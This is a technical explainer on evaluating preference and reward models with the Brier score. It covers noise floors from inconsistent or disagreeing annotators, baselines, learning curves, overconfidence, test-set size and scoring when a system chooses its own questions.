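A calibrated model can still score well above the floor. If a model gives Ben's favourite a 75% chance on every pair, it is perfectly calibrated, because 75% is the average of the true probabilities, 90% and 60%. Its expected score is 0.1875, which is 0.0225 above his floor. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (Mimori, Sasada and colleagues, 2020) uses a decomposition into calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss, which is the noise floor. The excess in Ben's case is grouping loss, which arises when a model makes the same prediction for choices with different true probabilities.

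### Inconsistent users and users who disagree

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of choosing A as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A. Under this definition, 70% could mean that every annotator wavers and picks A 70% of the time, or that 70% of annotators always pick A and the other 30% always pick B. If each person answers only once, the data look the same in both cases. But a model that predicts each person's own probability of choosing A can reach an expected Brier score of 0.21 at best in the first case and zero in the second.

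For a model that can't tell people apart, the floor on any question is

pooled floor = average of the individual floors + variance of people's probabilities

The two judges in Bradley's roast pork example had probabilities of 0.90 and 0.36 of preferring diet 2 to diet 1. The lowest expected Brier scores for the two judges are 0.09 and 0.23, which average 0.16. If a model doesn't know which judge is tasting, its best forecast is the average probability, 0.63, and its lowest expected score is 0.63 × 0.37, or 0.233. The extra 0.073 is the variance of the judges' probabilities, because each is 0.27 from the average and 0.27 squared is 0.073.

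A reward model trained on anonymous choices can therefore have a high minimum Brier score even if every annotator is perfectly consistent. More training on the same kind of data won't lower this minimum, but information about who is choosing might.

### How consistent are people's choices?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly tested how consistently people repeat their preferences. Participants compared two chatbot answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of the participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

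These rates may not carry over to other datasets. The researchers selected pairs whose answers differed substantially, so people might be less consistent on ordinary pairs. But participants could also answer "about the same", and a switch to that answer counted as inconsistent, though it is a much smaller change than a reversal.

Other kinds of judgment show a similar level of consistency. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. They gave the same rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases and for similarity of meaning in 19 of 24. No rating changed by more than one point.

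Agreement between different people also depends on how a study treats ties. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports that two human annotators comparing research ideas gave the same answer 44% of the time and contradicted each other 10% of the time. In the other 46%, one of them called a tie. If a developer forces people to choose on such pairs, many of the choices may be close to coin flips, each with a floor near 0.25. Dropping the ties lowers the floor but removes the hard questions from the test.

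*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports the average share of annotators who sided with the majority in three datasets of human judgments: 63% in MultiPref, 74% in HelpSteer2 and 84% in Reddit TL;DR. This measure overstates agreement when only a few people judge each pair. Four people flipping coins would produce an average majority share of 69%, so the 63% in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, is hardly evidence of a shared preference.

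Language models now make many of these comparisons in place of people, and they are inconsistent too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly gave language-model judges the same comparisons and found an average flip rate of 14%, with a maximum of 56%. The noise varies so widely between models that a floor measured on one judge is a poor guide to another's. In *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026), which compared human and AI reviews of conference papers, a GPT model's irreducible error was about a quarter of the human level, while a Llama model's was similar to the human level.

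### Estimating the floor

A developer can estimate the floor by asking the user each question twice. If the user picks A with probability p each time, her two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The floor is p(1 − p), or half the rate at which repeated answers disagree. Ana would contradict herself on 42% of pairs, which gives a floor of 0.21. Ben would contradict himself on 18% of his easy pairs and 48% of his hard ones, which averages to 33% and gives a floor of 0.165. The developer needs only the overall rate, so she doesn't have to know which pairs are hard.

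For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, this gives a floor of about 0.16 overall, 0.13 for strong preferences and 0.21 for slight ones. The overall figure comes from only 75 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least ±0.05. The paper tested its reward model only on strong preferences, because the slight ones were so inconsistent. That choice is reasonable, but it lowers the floor, so a Brier score from such a test would look better than one from the full range of questions.

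The method assumes that the two answers are independent and that the user's tastes stay the same. If she remembers her earlier answer and repeats it, the estimate will be too low. If her tastes change between sessions, the estimate will overstate her inconsistency on any one day. A gap of a few days seems like a decent compromise.

The developer can also use several annotators who each answer once. If a share m of n annotators picks A, the estimated floor for that question is

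n/(n − 1) × m(1 − m)

For example, if four out of five people pick A, m(1 − m) is 0.16 and the estimate is 0.20. The estimate includes the factor n/(n − 1) because a small panel tends to be more unanimous than the population it comes from. This method estimates the *pooled* floor, which includes disagreement between people, so the estimate would be too high for an assistant that has information about its individual user.

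*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that at least about a third of the error on GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels, is irreducible. Such estimates are much more precise with more annotators per item, so the paper suggests that dataset designers choose the number of annotators based on the precision they need.

Many preference datasets keep only the majority's answer, which changes both the floor and the best forecast. Suppose each annotator has a 70% chance of picking A. A majority of five annotators picks A 84% of the time, so the best forecast of the majority label is 0.84 and its floor is about 0.14. The floor for a single person's choice is still 0.21. A model that scores well on majority labels predicts a panel's decision, so its forecasts would be overconfident for one person's choice.

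### Comparing predictions with a panel's votes

A model can predict the share of people who will choose A instead of predicting one choice at a time. Halpern and colleagues do this with a weighted ensemble of reward models. The predicted share is the total weight of the reward models that score A higher than B. If models with weights of 0.5 and 0.2 score A higher and a model with a weight of 0.3 scores B higher, the predicted share is 70%.

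Halpern and colleagues call an ensemble "ε-pairwise calibrated" if the average squared gap between the predicted share and the true share is at most ε. This average is the Brier score with the noise floor removed, so a perfect model would score zero. Their definition is stricter than the pairwise calibration that Thies and colleagues define, which a model can meet by always predicting 50%. Under the stricter definition, that model has a large error on any pair where most annotators agree.

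In practice, nobody knows the true share. The developer has a panel of n annotators, and their votes differ from the true share by chance. Halpern and colleagues prove that this adds a constant to the expected error. The constant is the average of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true share. If the true share is 70% on every pair, a perfect model would get these scores:

| Annotators per pair | Expected score of a perfect model |
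|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.002 |

With one annotator, the measure is the ordinary Brier score and the constant is the whole noise floor. Halpern and colleagues also use the name "Brier score" for the gap between predicted and observed shares, so a model with a published score of 0.05 might be no better than one with a score of 0.21. To compare published scores, readers need to know whether each target was a single choice or a panel's share.

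The constant is the same for every model tested on the same votes, so it doesn't affect which one comes out best. Halpern and colleagues therefore leave it in. But it does distort comparisons between datasets with panels of different sizes. Mimori and colleagues derive a correction, which for two options is to subtract

m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

from the squared gap on each pair. If a model predicts 70% and three of four annotators pick A, the squared gap is 0.0025 and the correction is 0.0625, so the result is −0.06. A negative value for one pair is meaningless by itself, but over many pairs the corrected average has the right expected value. The correction requires at least two annotators per pair. Mimori and colleagues tested it on a simulated perfect predictor with two or five labels per case. The uncorrected estimates were clearly too high and the corrected ones were close to the true value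 of zero.

Even without the correction, the panel's size limits how much of the error could be noise. Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict the share of votes for an answer, using a reward based on the Brier score. On 1,000 test prompts with ten votes each, the average squared gap between the predicted and observed shares was 0.076, compared with 0.116 when they read probabilities off the untrained model's outputs. With ten votes, chance accounts for at most about 0.025 of the trained model's 0.076. The other 0.051 or more is real error, so the model was still typically off by at least about 23 percentage points. The votes came from another language model playing different personas, so the result is weak evidence about human panels.

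Halpern and colleagues prove that some ensemble of k reward models has an error of at most 1/(4k), so five models are enough for an error of 0.05. They prove this by considering k annotators drawn at random and using their preferences as the reward models. This argument doesn't provide a practical way to find such an ensemble, and finding a perfectly calibrated one is computationally intractable in general (unless P = NP). They therefore build ensembles one model at a time, training each new reward model on the error that remains.

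The experiments tested ensembles of up to eight models on the three human datasets and on PersonalLLM, where the ten "annotators" are reward models. The benchmark was the best possible single reward model that always gives one answer a probability of 100%. On a pair that splits annotators 70 to 30, this model predicts 100% for the majority answer, so the squared gap between its prediction and the annotators' 70% is 0.09. Ensembles of two to four models beat this benchmark on new prompts, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

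The benchmark is weak, though, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model isn't limited to all-or-nothing votes and can predict 70% for such a pair. The experiment shows that several fixed viewpoints represent disagreement better than one does, but it doesn't show that an ensemble predicts annotators' choices better than a single reward model's probabilities do.

### Skill scores and baselines

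The Brier skill score measures how much a model improves on a baseline:

skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

The skill score is 0 if the model is no better than the baseline, 1 if the model's Brier score is zero, and negative if the model is worse than the baseline. Against a baseline that always predicts 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25, Ana's model has a skill score of 1 − 0.215/0.25 = 0.14 and Ben's has 0.28. This still wrongly ranks Ben's model above Ana's, because Ana's is closer to the best possible skill score, which is 0.16 for Ana and 0.34 for Ben.

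Economists use a measure called completeness that takes the floor into account. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) introduced it to show how much of the predictable variation in human behaviour a theory captures. With Brier scores, it is

completeness = (baseline − model) / (baseline − floor)

This is 0.035/0.04, or 88%, for Ana's model and 0.07/0.085, or 82%, for Ben's, which puts them in the right order.

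Completeness depends on the estimate of the floor. If Ana's true floor were 0.19, her model's completeness would be 58% instead of 88%. Without repeated choices, researchers often train a very flexible model and treat its error as the floor. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) does this for a theory of how people compare options. The theory captured 70% of the predictable variation in choices between options with several attributes, and over 90% in choices between lotteries and between payments at different times. But if the flexible model misses a pattern, its error is above the true floor and the theory looks more complete than it is. These figures also measure how well the theory predicts how often people in general choose each option, so they don't show how well it would predict any one person's choices.

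The choice of baseline matters just as much. A 50% baseline makes sense if the labels A and B are arbitrary. If they mean something, such as "direct flight" and "cheaper flight", the rate at which the user picks each one is a harder baseline to beat. Suppose she picks the direct flight 80% of the time. Predicting 80% every time gives a Brier score of 0.16, which is the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition. Predicting the direct flight with certainty would be worse, at 0.20. A model that scores 0.17 has a skill score of 0.32 against the 50% baseline but −0.06 against the 80% one, so predicting 80% every time would be better than using the model. The developer should estimate this rate from the training choices, because the model doesn't have access to the test choices either.

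*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows how an accuracy that sounds better than chance can mislead. Existing reward models predicted people's choices correctly 58.8% of the time on average, and a language-model judge 59.6%. Always guessing the more common choice would have been about as accurate.

### A baseline that knows only the position

People and language models may favour an option because of where it appears. A position-only baseline tests for this by estimating how often the chooser picks the first option and predicting that probability every time.

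Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, used this baseline to study choices made by language models. They told two Qwen models, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, to act as a patient, a physician or an operations manager and choose between ways of running an emergency department. Each option had an average waiting time and weekly opening hours for the department's minor injuries unit. For each Qwen model and role, the researchers fitted a preference model to choices on 24 pairs of options, using each option's waiting time, opening hours and position. They tested it on 31 other pairs, shown in both orders, giving 62 held-out responses.

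For the smaller Qwen model, the preference model was 86% to 90% accurate. The position-only baseline had the same accuracy in all three roles, because both always predicted that Qwen would pick the first option. The preference model improved on the baseline's Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.006, and all three 95% intervals for the improvement included zero.

The larger Qwen model also favoured the first option, but in two of the three roles its choices clearly depended on the waiting times and opening hours too. The skill scores below are calculated from the published Brier scores:

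| | Patient | Operations manager |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, position only | 0.170 | 0.213 |
| Brier score, preference model | 0.095 | 0.142 |
| Skill score against 50% | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Skill score against position only | 0.44 | 0.33 |

For the physician role, the improvement was 0.009, with an interval from −0.030 to 0.048, so the result was inconclusive.

Part of the improvement in the patient role may be due to a poorly fitted baseline. Qwen picked the first option in 82.3% of the held-out responses, and a constant forecast of 82.3% would have scored 0.146. The baseline scored 0.170, so the rate fitted to its training pairs must have been rather different. The preference model's 0.095 would still be clearly better than 0.146, but its skill score would be 0.35 instead of 0.44.

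Boresta and colleagues also repeated the training questions in the same order and got the same answer 75.0% to 89.6% of the time, depending on the model and role. The lowest Brier score a model can reach is half the disagreement rate, or roughly 0.05 to 0.125 here. A score of 0.095 may therefore leave little room for improvement, even though it comes from a chooser that picked the same option in both orders on only 35% of the held-out pairs in the patient role.

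## How does the score change as the model learns from more choices?

A preference model's Brier score on held-out choices usually falls quickly at first, then more slowly as it approaches the noise floor. It can start out worse than 0.25, the score for predicting 50% every time, because a model that has seen only a few choices tends to be overconfident. This pattern depends on the training choices being a random sample of the choices the model has to predict, which they aren't when a system picks its own questions.

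### Noise, bias and variance

If the user picks A with probability p and the model forecasts q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². But q itself depends on luck. Had the user made her training choices on another day, a few of them would have gone the other way, and the model would have learned a different q. Let q̄ be the average forecast over all the training samples she might have produced. Writing q − p as (q − q̄) + (q̄ − p), squaring and averaging gives

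expected score = p(1 − p) + (q̄ − p)² + Var(q)

because the cross term averages to zero. In words, the expected score is the noise floor plus the squared bias plus the variance. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the forecasts of many models, each trained on a different sample. Variance is how much the forecast changes from one sample to another.

More training choices reduce the variance, because each one has less influence on the forecast. They reduce the bias only if the model is flexible enough to represent the user's true probabilities. For a whole test set, each term is an average over its choices.

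### Learning a single probability

Suppose a traveller repeatedly chooses between the same two flights and picks A 70% of the time. After n choices, k of them for A, the obvious forecast is the observed frequency, k/n. This forecast is unbiased with variance 0.21/n, so its expected score is 0.21(1 + 1/n). After one choice that is 0.42, because the forecast is either 0% or 100%. The observed frequency needs at least six choices to have a lower expected score than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25.

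A more cautious rule is to forecast (k + 1)/(n + 2), which adds one imaginary choice of each flight before counting. The forecast's squared bias is 0.16/(n + 2)² and its variance is 0.21n/(n + 2)².

| Choices seen | Expected score of k/n | Expected score of (k + 1)/(n + 2) | Squared bias of (k + 1)/(n + 2) | Variance of (k + 1)/(n + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.250 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.251 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
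| 2 | 0.315 | 0.246 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.252 | 0.235 | 0.003 | 0.021 |
| 6 | 0.245 | 0.232 | 0.003 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.221 | 0.219 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

The cautious rule scores better throughout, though the difference is negligible by 100 choices. Its score gets slightly worse after the first choice. If the traveller picks A, the forecast moves from 0.50 to 0.67, close to the true probability of 0.70. But 30% of the time she picks B, and the forecast moves to 0.33, much further from 0.70 than 0.50 was. On average the error grows slightly, because the first choice cuts the squared bias in the table by 0.022 but adds 0.023 of variance.

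This early rise occurs for any pair whose true probability is between about 0.30 and 0.70. For a pair at exactly 50%, the initial forecast is perfect, so learning can only make it worse at first. For a pair at 90%, the expected score falls from 0.25 to 0.17 after a single choice. If the user's true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected score averaged over all her pairs is 1/6 + 1/(6(n + 2)), where n is the number of choices seen per pair. This average falls with every choice, from 0.250 to 0.222 after the first and 0.208 after the second. A small rise in the first few rounds therefore doesn't indicate a bug, especially for a user with weak preferences.

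### Why models are overconfident early on

Predictions based on the observed frequency are overconfident because they count chance variation in the sample as real preference. If a user's true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, she will pick A 86% of the time (6/7) on pairs where she has picked it five times out of five, but the observed frequency predicts 100%. On pairs where she has picked A four times out of five, she will pick it 71% of the time, but the observed frequency predicts 80%. The cautious rule gives the correct 86% and 71%, so it is calibrated for this user. It would still be overconfident for a user whose true probabilities are all close to 50%.

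A model can remain overconfident even after choices outnumber parameters. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove that ordinary logistic regression is overconfident even when the data come from a logistic model and examples far outnumber parameters. The result depends on the shape of the logistic curve. With a different curve and a suitable loss function, they found a model that is underconfident at some probabilities.

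Large reward models also become better calibrated with more data. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a coding agent's work would pass its tests. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual pass rates, was 0.481 with 500 training examples and about one-seventh of that with 100,000. The average squared gap is at least the square of the average gap, so miscalibration contributed at least 0.23 to the Brier score of the 500-example model and at least about 0.005 to that of the 100,000-example model. The labels were test results rather than people's choices, but the model learns a yes/no probability in the same way.

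### Models with many parameters

Few preference models learn each pair separately. A typical one describes the difference between two options by d numbers, such as the differences in price and duration, and multiplies each by a weight to get the difference in score. If the true probabilities really follow this formula, and the developer fits the weights by maximum likelihood to a large number n of random choices, then

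expected score − noise floor ≤ about d/(4n)

Let x be the list of d differences for one pair, and let I be the average of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over all pairs. The matrix I measures how much information one choice gives about the weights.

1. For large n, the fitted weights scatter around the true ones with covariance I⁻¹/n. The predicted score difference for a pair therefore has variance xᵀI⁻¹x/n.
2. A small error e in the score difference changes the predicted probability by about p(1 − p)e. The expected squared error of the probability is therefore about p²(1 − p)² xᵀI⁻¹x/n.
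3. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, this is at most p(1 − p) xᵀI⁻¹x/(4n). The average of p(1 − p) xᵀI⁻¹x over all pairs is exactly d, which gives the bound.

The single pair of flights has d = 1, so the bound is 0.25/n, and the excess was 0.21/n. A Bradley-Terry model of ten flights has nine free parameters, because only differences between scores matter. Its expected score would be at most about 0.023 above the floor after 100 random choices, and at most 0.0025 above it after 900. Getting within 0.01 of the floor takes up to 25 choices per parameter. The model needs fewer choices when the user is decisive, because p(1 − p) is then well below 1/4.

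Real systems for one user often have far less data than that. Zhou and Biyik train networks with more than 4,000 weights on 68 choices. Even after restricting the search to 200 directions, they have about three unknowns for every choice, so the formula doesn't apply. Such a system has to rely heavily on assumptions made before the first choice. This can still work, at least for predicting which option the user will choose. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), a system learned each participant's taste in vibration signals in 40 rounds and correctly predicted 92.3% of held-out choices on average, with a range from 85% to 100%. High accuracy is easier to achieve than a good Brier score, though, because the forecast only has to be on the right side of 50%.

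### Scores that run to infinity

With few choices, maximum likelihood may have no finite solution. Suppose a user has compared A with B once and picked A. The log loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.05 if A's is 3 points higher and 0.007 if it is 5 points higher. The loss keeps falling as A's score rises further above B's, so the best-fitting difference is infinite and the model predicts A with certainty.

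The same thing happens with more options whenever they can be split into two groups so that the options in one group won every comparison with options in the other. For one pair, a single contradictory choice stops it, but that choice can take a while to appear. A traveller who picks A 70% of the time has a 17% chance of giving the same answer five times in a row.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how a large dataset can hide this problem. In their example, three options have true scores of 1, 0 and 0, and the dataset compares option 1 with option 2 a thousand times but with option 3 only once. Option 3 has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it does, the fitted model ranks it infinitely far above option 1, and a system that picks the model's top-ranked option will choose it every time. If test pairs come in the same proportions, the expected log loss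 is infinite, but the mistake adds only about 0.0005 to the expected Brier score, which therefore gives a developer almost no warning of errors on rare comparisons.

The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption that extreme scores are unlikely. The developer applies it by adding a penalty, such as (λ/2)(s_A − s_B)², to the log loss. After one choice of A, the predicted probability of A is then 0.60 with λ = 1 and 0.84 with λ = 0.1, instead of 1. As choices accumulate, the log loss outweighs the penalty. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses such a prior in tournaments between a language model's arguments, where some arguments win or lose every match. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proves a similar result for a reward model. Its training objective includes a penalty that grows without limit as a predicted probability approaches 1, so the best-fitting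 probability is always below 1.

An ensemble, which averages the probabilities from several models trained from different random starting points, can also improve the score. Suppose three models give option A probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, which average 0.83. Whatever the user picks, the squared error of the average is lower than the models' average squared error by exactly the variance of their forecasts, here 0.028. In Zhou and Biyik's calibration test, an ensemble of five networks that chose its own questions had the lowest Brier score, and Zhou and Biyik's method came second. The test covered one task with three runs per method, so the order could easily change.

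When the recorded choices contain no contradictions, the members of an ensemble all grow more certain of the same predictions, and an ensemble gains nothing when its members agree. *RewardUQ* therefore uses a penalty to discourage each member from moving far from its random starting weights, which limits extreme scores and keeps the members different. After training on about 62,000 comparisons, the ensembles and a model with a Gaussian prior were about equally well calibrated, with calibration errors below 0.1. This is partly because the researchers had preferred settings with a calibration error below 0.05 on their validation data.

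### More choices or more passes?

A developer can train a model for longer by collecting more choices or by making more complete passes, called epochs, through the existing ones. New choices add information about the user, while extra epochs only fit the model more closely to the old choices, including their random noise. The horizontal axis of a learning curve therefore needs to specify whether it counts choices or epochs, because "training steps" could mean either.

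The update rule given earlier for the flight scores illustrates the difference. Suppose the traveller who picks A 70% of the time has made one choice, the two scores start out equal, and the step size η is 0.5. The model goes over that one choice repeatedly:

| Passes | Probability given to the flight she picked | Expected Brier score | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.245 | 58% |
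| 10 | 0.91 | 0.350 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.412 | 58% |

After one training pass, the model's Brier score is slightly better than a coin flip's. After a hundred passes, it is almost as bad as the score of 0.42 from using the observed frequency as the prediction. Accuracy stays the same throughout because the model always gives the same option the highest probability.

Accuracy can rise while the Brier score gets worse. A model that gives its favourite a 75% probability in every choice and is right 75% of the time scores 0.188. If further passes over the training data raise its accuracy to 77% but its confidence to 98%, its score worsens to 0.221.

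Researchers have known for years that a neural network's loss on validation data, which the developer holds out to monitor training, can start to rise partway through training. In an example from *The Secret Sharer* (2018), this happened at epoch 16, while the training loss kept falling. *AI- and HPC-enabled Lead Generation for SARS-CoV-2* (2021) trained a network on 278 examples, and after about 50 epochs its validation accuracy levelled off and its validation loss began to rise. A textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), reproduces the effect on purpose with 12 noisy training images. Validation loss fell to a low of 0.456 at epoch 277 and rose to 0.573 by epoch 400, when the network classified every training image correctly but only 72.7% of the validation images. All three used log loss or a similar measure, which penalizes confident errors more than the Brier score does, so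 a Brier score might start rising later or rise less sharply.

The standard advice for reward models used to be to stop training after one epoch. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, and the test loss began to rise after one or two epochs. They also explain why stopping early works. If all scores start equal, one training step on the whole dataset sets each option's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In their three-option example, option 1 has about 460 more wins than losses, option 2 has about 460 fewer, and option 3 has one more or one fewer. Option 3's score therefore falls between the other two, whichever way its single comparison went. Stopping early acts like a prior because options with few comparisons keep scores close to their starting values.

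"Iterative Data Smoothing: Mitigating Reward Overfitting and Overoptimization in RLHF" proposes a method that allows more training passes over the same data. After each pass, the method replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction. With a weight of 0.7 on the prediction, a label of 1 and a prediction of 0.8 give a new label of 0.86. Labels on rare comparisons drift towards 0.5 before the model has learned much from them. In the paper's experiments, the test loss kept falling until training converged.

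Newer work casts doubt on the one-epoch rule, at least for accuracy. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with various settings and tested how often they picked the one correct answer out of four. Eight of their 18 best models were trained on the data twice. The benchmark mostly scores accuracy, so it is unclear whether these models became overconfident in the second epoch.

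There is some evidence that a language model can keep getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones while its loss gets worse. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports on a one-billion-parameter model trained for 64 passes over the same 1.5 billion words and word fragments. Its validation loss rose, but the gap between its losses on right and wrong answers kept widening. The paper suggests overconfidence on some passages as a plausible cause of the rising loss.

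The training objective, and not only repetition, can cause miscalibration. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) started with a model that predicted the outcomes of actions accurately and trained it further on comparisons. One form of Bradley-Terry training raised the divergence between the predicted and true probabilities from 0.025 to more than 0.43, while training on the same comparisons with another objective left it at about 0.03. The distorted model still ordered situations correctly by risk, and choosing a new decision threshold removed nearly all the practical loss. Since the data were the same, the objective caused the distortion, and fewer passes might not have fixed it.

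The simplest safeguard is to compute the Brier score on validation choices after each pass and keep the version with the lowest score. If a later version ranks options better but is overconfident, shrinking all its score differences by the same factor, called temperature scaling, may be better than discarding it. The final score should come from a third set of choices not used in the selection, because the lowest of several validation scores is low partly by luck.

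### Why the score stops improving

When the score levels off despite new choices, the likely explanations are that the model has reached the noise floor, that it is too simple, or that the new choices contain little information about the ones in the test.

The model that gave Ben's favourite a 75% chance on every pair is too simple if it has only one setting for how consistent he is. Such a model can't learn that he wavers more on some pairs than on others, so squared bias will keep its score 0.0225 above his noise floor however many choices he makes.

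In the example from Zhu and colleagues, another thousand comparisons between options 1 and 2 would provide no information about option 3. The mix of training data also affects calibration. When Shum and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed but changed the ratio of successful to failed examples from 2:1 to 1:8, calibration error on one set of test runs rose from 0.080 to 0.349. AUC, which measures how well the scores separate successes from failures, fell only from 0.805 to 0.778.

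Three checks help to tell the explanations apart:

| Explanation | Score compared with the estimated floor | Larger model, same choices | Different kinds of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor reached | About equal | No improvement | No improvement |
| Model too simple | Higher | Improvement | Little improvement |
| Data uninformative | Higher | Little improvement | Improvement |

The first check needs an estimate of the floor, for instance from questions the user has answered twice. If the training and held-out scores are close together and both well above the floor, the model is probably too simple. If the training score is much lower than the held-out score, variance is still a problem, and more choices of the same kind should help.

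Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the larger-model check in *WorldPM*, training preference models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of forum answers. They used the forum users' votes as labels, and each model saw each pair only once. On test sets with deliberately flawed answers, the loss fell steadily for models of every size. On several test sets with objectively right and wrong answers, only the larger models kept improving, so the smaller ones were probably too simple. On test sets of subjective preferences, the loss showed no clear trend at any model size.

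The researchers attribute the subjective result to style. As training went on, their models' predictions depended less on features such as length, while in some of the test sets people preferred longer or richer answers. If that explanation is right, the training data and the test sets are mismatched, and neither more forum votes nor a larger model would fix that. Disagreement between people could also have contributed, and measuring the floor on those test sets would help separate the two causes.

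A plateau may also be temporary. The 72-billion-parameter model's training loss declined gradually, then dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. A system with one user will never collect millions of choices, so in practice a long plateau is permanent unless the developer changes the model or the questions.

### How many test choices are enough?

With a small test set, chance can easily hide the whole learning curve. Suppose a model has learned that the traveller picks A 70% of the time. Its loss on each choice is 0.09 if she picks A and 0.49 if she picks B. The average is 0.21 and the standard deviation is

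0.4 × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.18

The standard error of the Brier score is this number divided by the square root of the number of test choices, which gives 0.026 for 50 choices. Even a perfect model of this user would improve on always answering 50% by only 0.25 − 0.21 = 0.04, or about one and a half standard errors. With about 84 test choices, that gain equals two standard errors. Even then, a perfect model's measured gain would reach two standard errors only about half the time, because it is as likely to fall below 0.04 as above it. The developer needs about 170 test choices for an 80% chance of measuring a gain of at least two standard errors.

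Detecting small improvements requires far more test choices, because halving the standard error takes four times as many. With the 3,000 test choices that Zhou and Biyik used, the standard error in this example would be 0.003. Only a simulated user will answer that many questions.

When comparing two versions of a model, the developer can save many choices by testing both on the same ones. For each choice, she subtracts one version's loss from the other's, then calculates the average and standard error of the differences. Suppose the old version gives A a probability of 0.6 and the new one 0.7, which is correct:

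| User picks | Loss of old version | Loss of new version | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (70% of the time) | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| B (30% of the time) | 0.36 | 0.49 | −0.13 |

The improvement has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.09. The developer needs 336 choices for the mean to equal two standard errors. If she tested each version on a separate set of choices, she would need 1,680 per version. Testing both versions on the same choices requires fewer because both score worse when the user makes a surprising choice, and this shared noise cancels when she compares them. The more similar their forecasts are, the more of the noise cancels.

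These formulas assume that the test choices are independent. If a user answers the same question several times or in both orders, her answers are probably related, so the developer should average the differences for each question before calculating the standard error. The 62 held-out responses per role in the study by Boresta and colleagues, for example, cover at most 31 independent questions.

A standard error from the test choices also shows only how much the score of *this* trained model might change with other test choices. Another training sample or random starting point would have produced a different model. This second source of variation is the variance term, and it is largest early in training, when the model has seen few choices. To find out whether a *method* learns faster, the developer has to repeat the whole training several times with new samples and compare the average curves.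 For an assistant already serving one person, the developer usually only needs to know whether today's version predicts her choices better than last week's, and can measure this with a paired test on the same held-out choices.

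## How can progress be measured while the system chooses its own questions?

The safest way to measure progress is to score predictions on randomly drawn questions, because a system that picks its own questions tends to pick ones it can't predict. In the extreme case, it asks only about pairs it predicts at exactly 50%. Its Brier score on those pairs stays at 0.25 no matter how many questions it asks, even if it learns to predict the user's everyday choices very well.

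### Why the best questions are hard to predict

Systems have a good reason to pick such questions. A common rule is to ask the question with the highest information gain:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

The averages run over many models that are all plausible given the user's answers so far. H is entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. It is 1 for a prediction of 50% and 0 for a prediction of 0% or 100%. Here are two pairs of flights and two equally plausible models of the traveller:

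| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average prediction | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second pair | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |

Either question gives a Brier loss of 0.25. But the system learns nothing from the first, because both models predict 50%. The answer to the second is evidence about which model is right, and it moves the average prediction for that pair to 82% or 18%.

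*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) derives the 50% rule for a system that can construct any pair of items. The researchers represent the user as a point in the same space as the items and assume that the system's uncertainty about her position follows a bell curve. The two items in the most informative pair then lie on opposite sides of the system's best guess, at equal distances from it, so the predicted probability is exactly 0.5. They also argue that people answer unreliably when two items are nearly identical or have nothing in common, so their method favours items a moderate distance apart.

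### Scoring each choice before learning from it

The easiest way to measure progress is to use answers that the system already collects, so the user does no extra work. The system records its prediction before the user answers, then scores the prediction before learning from the answer. Statisticians call this prequential evaluation, short for "predictive sequential". The model can't do well by memorising answers, because it predicts each one before seeing it.

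The average Brier score on questions the system chose is biased in two ways. Those questions are usually harder than the ones the system will get in use. The average also includes predictions from earlier, less accurate versions of the model, so it lags behind the current version's performance.

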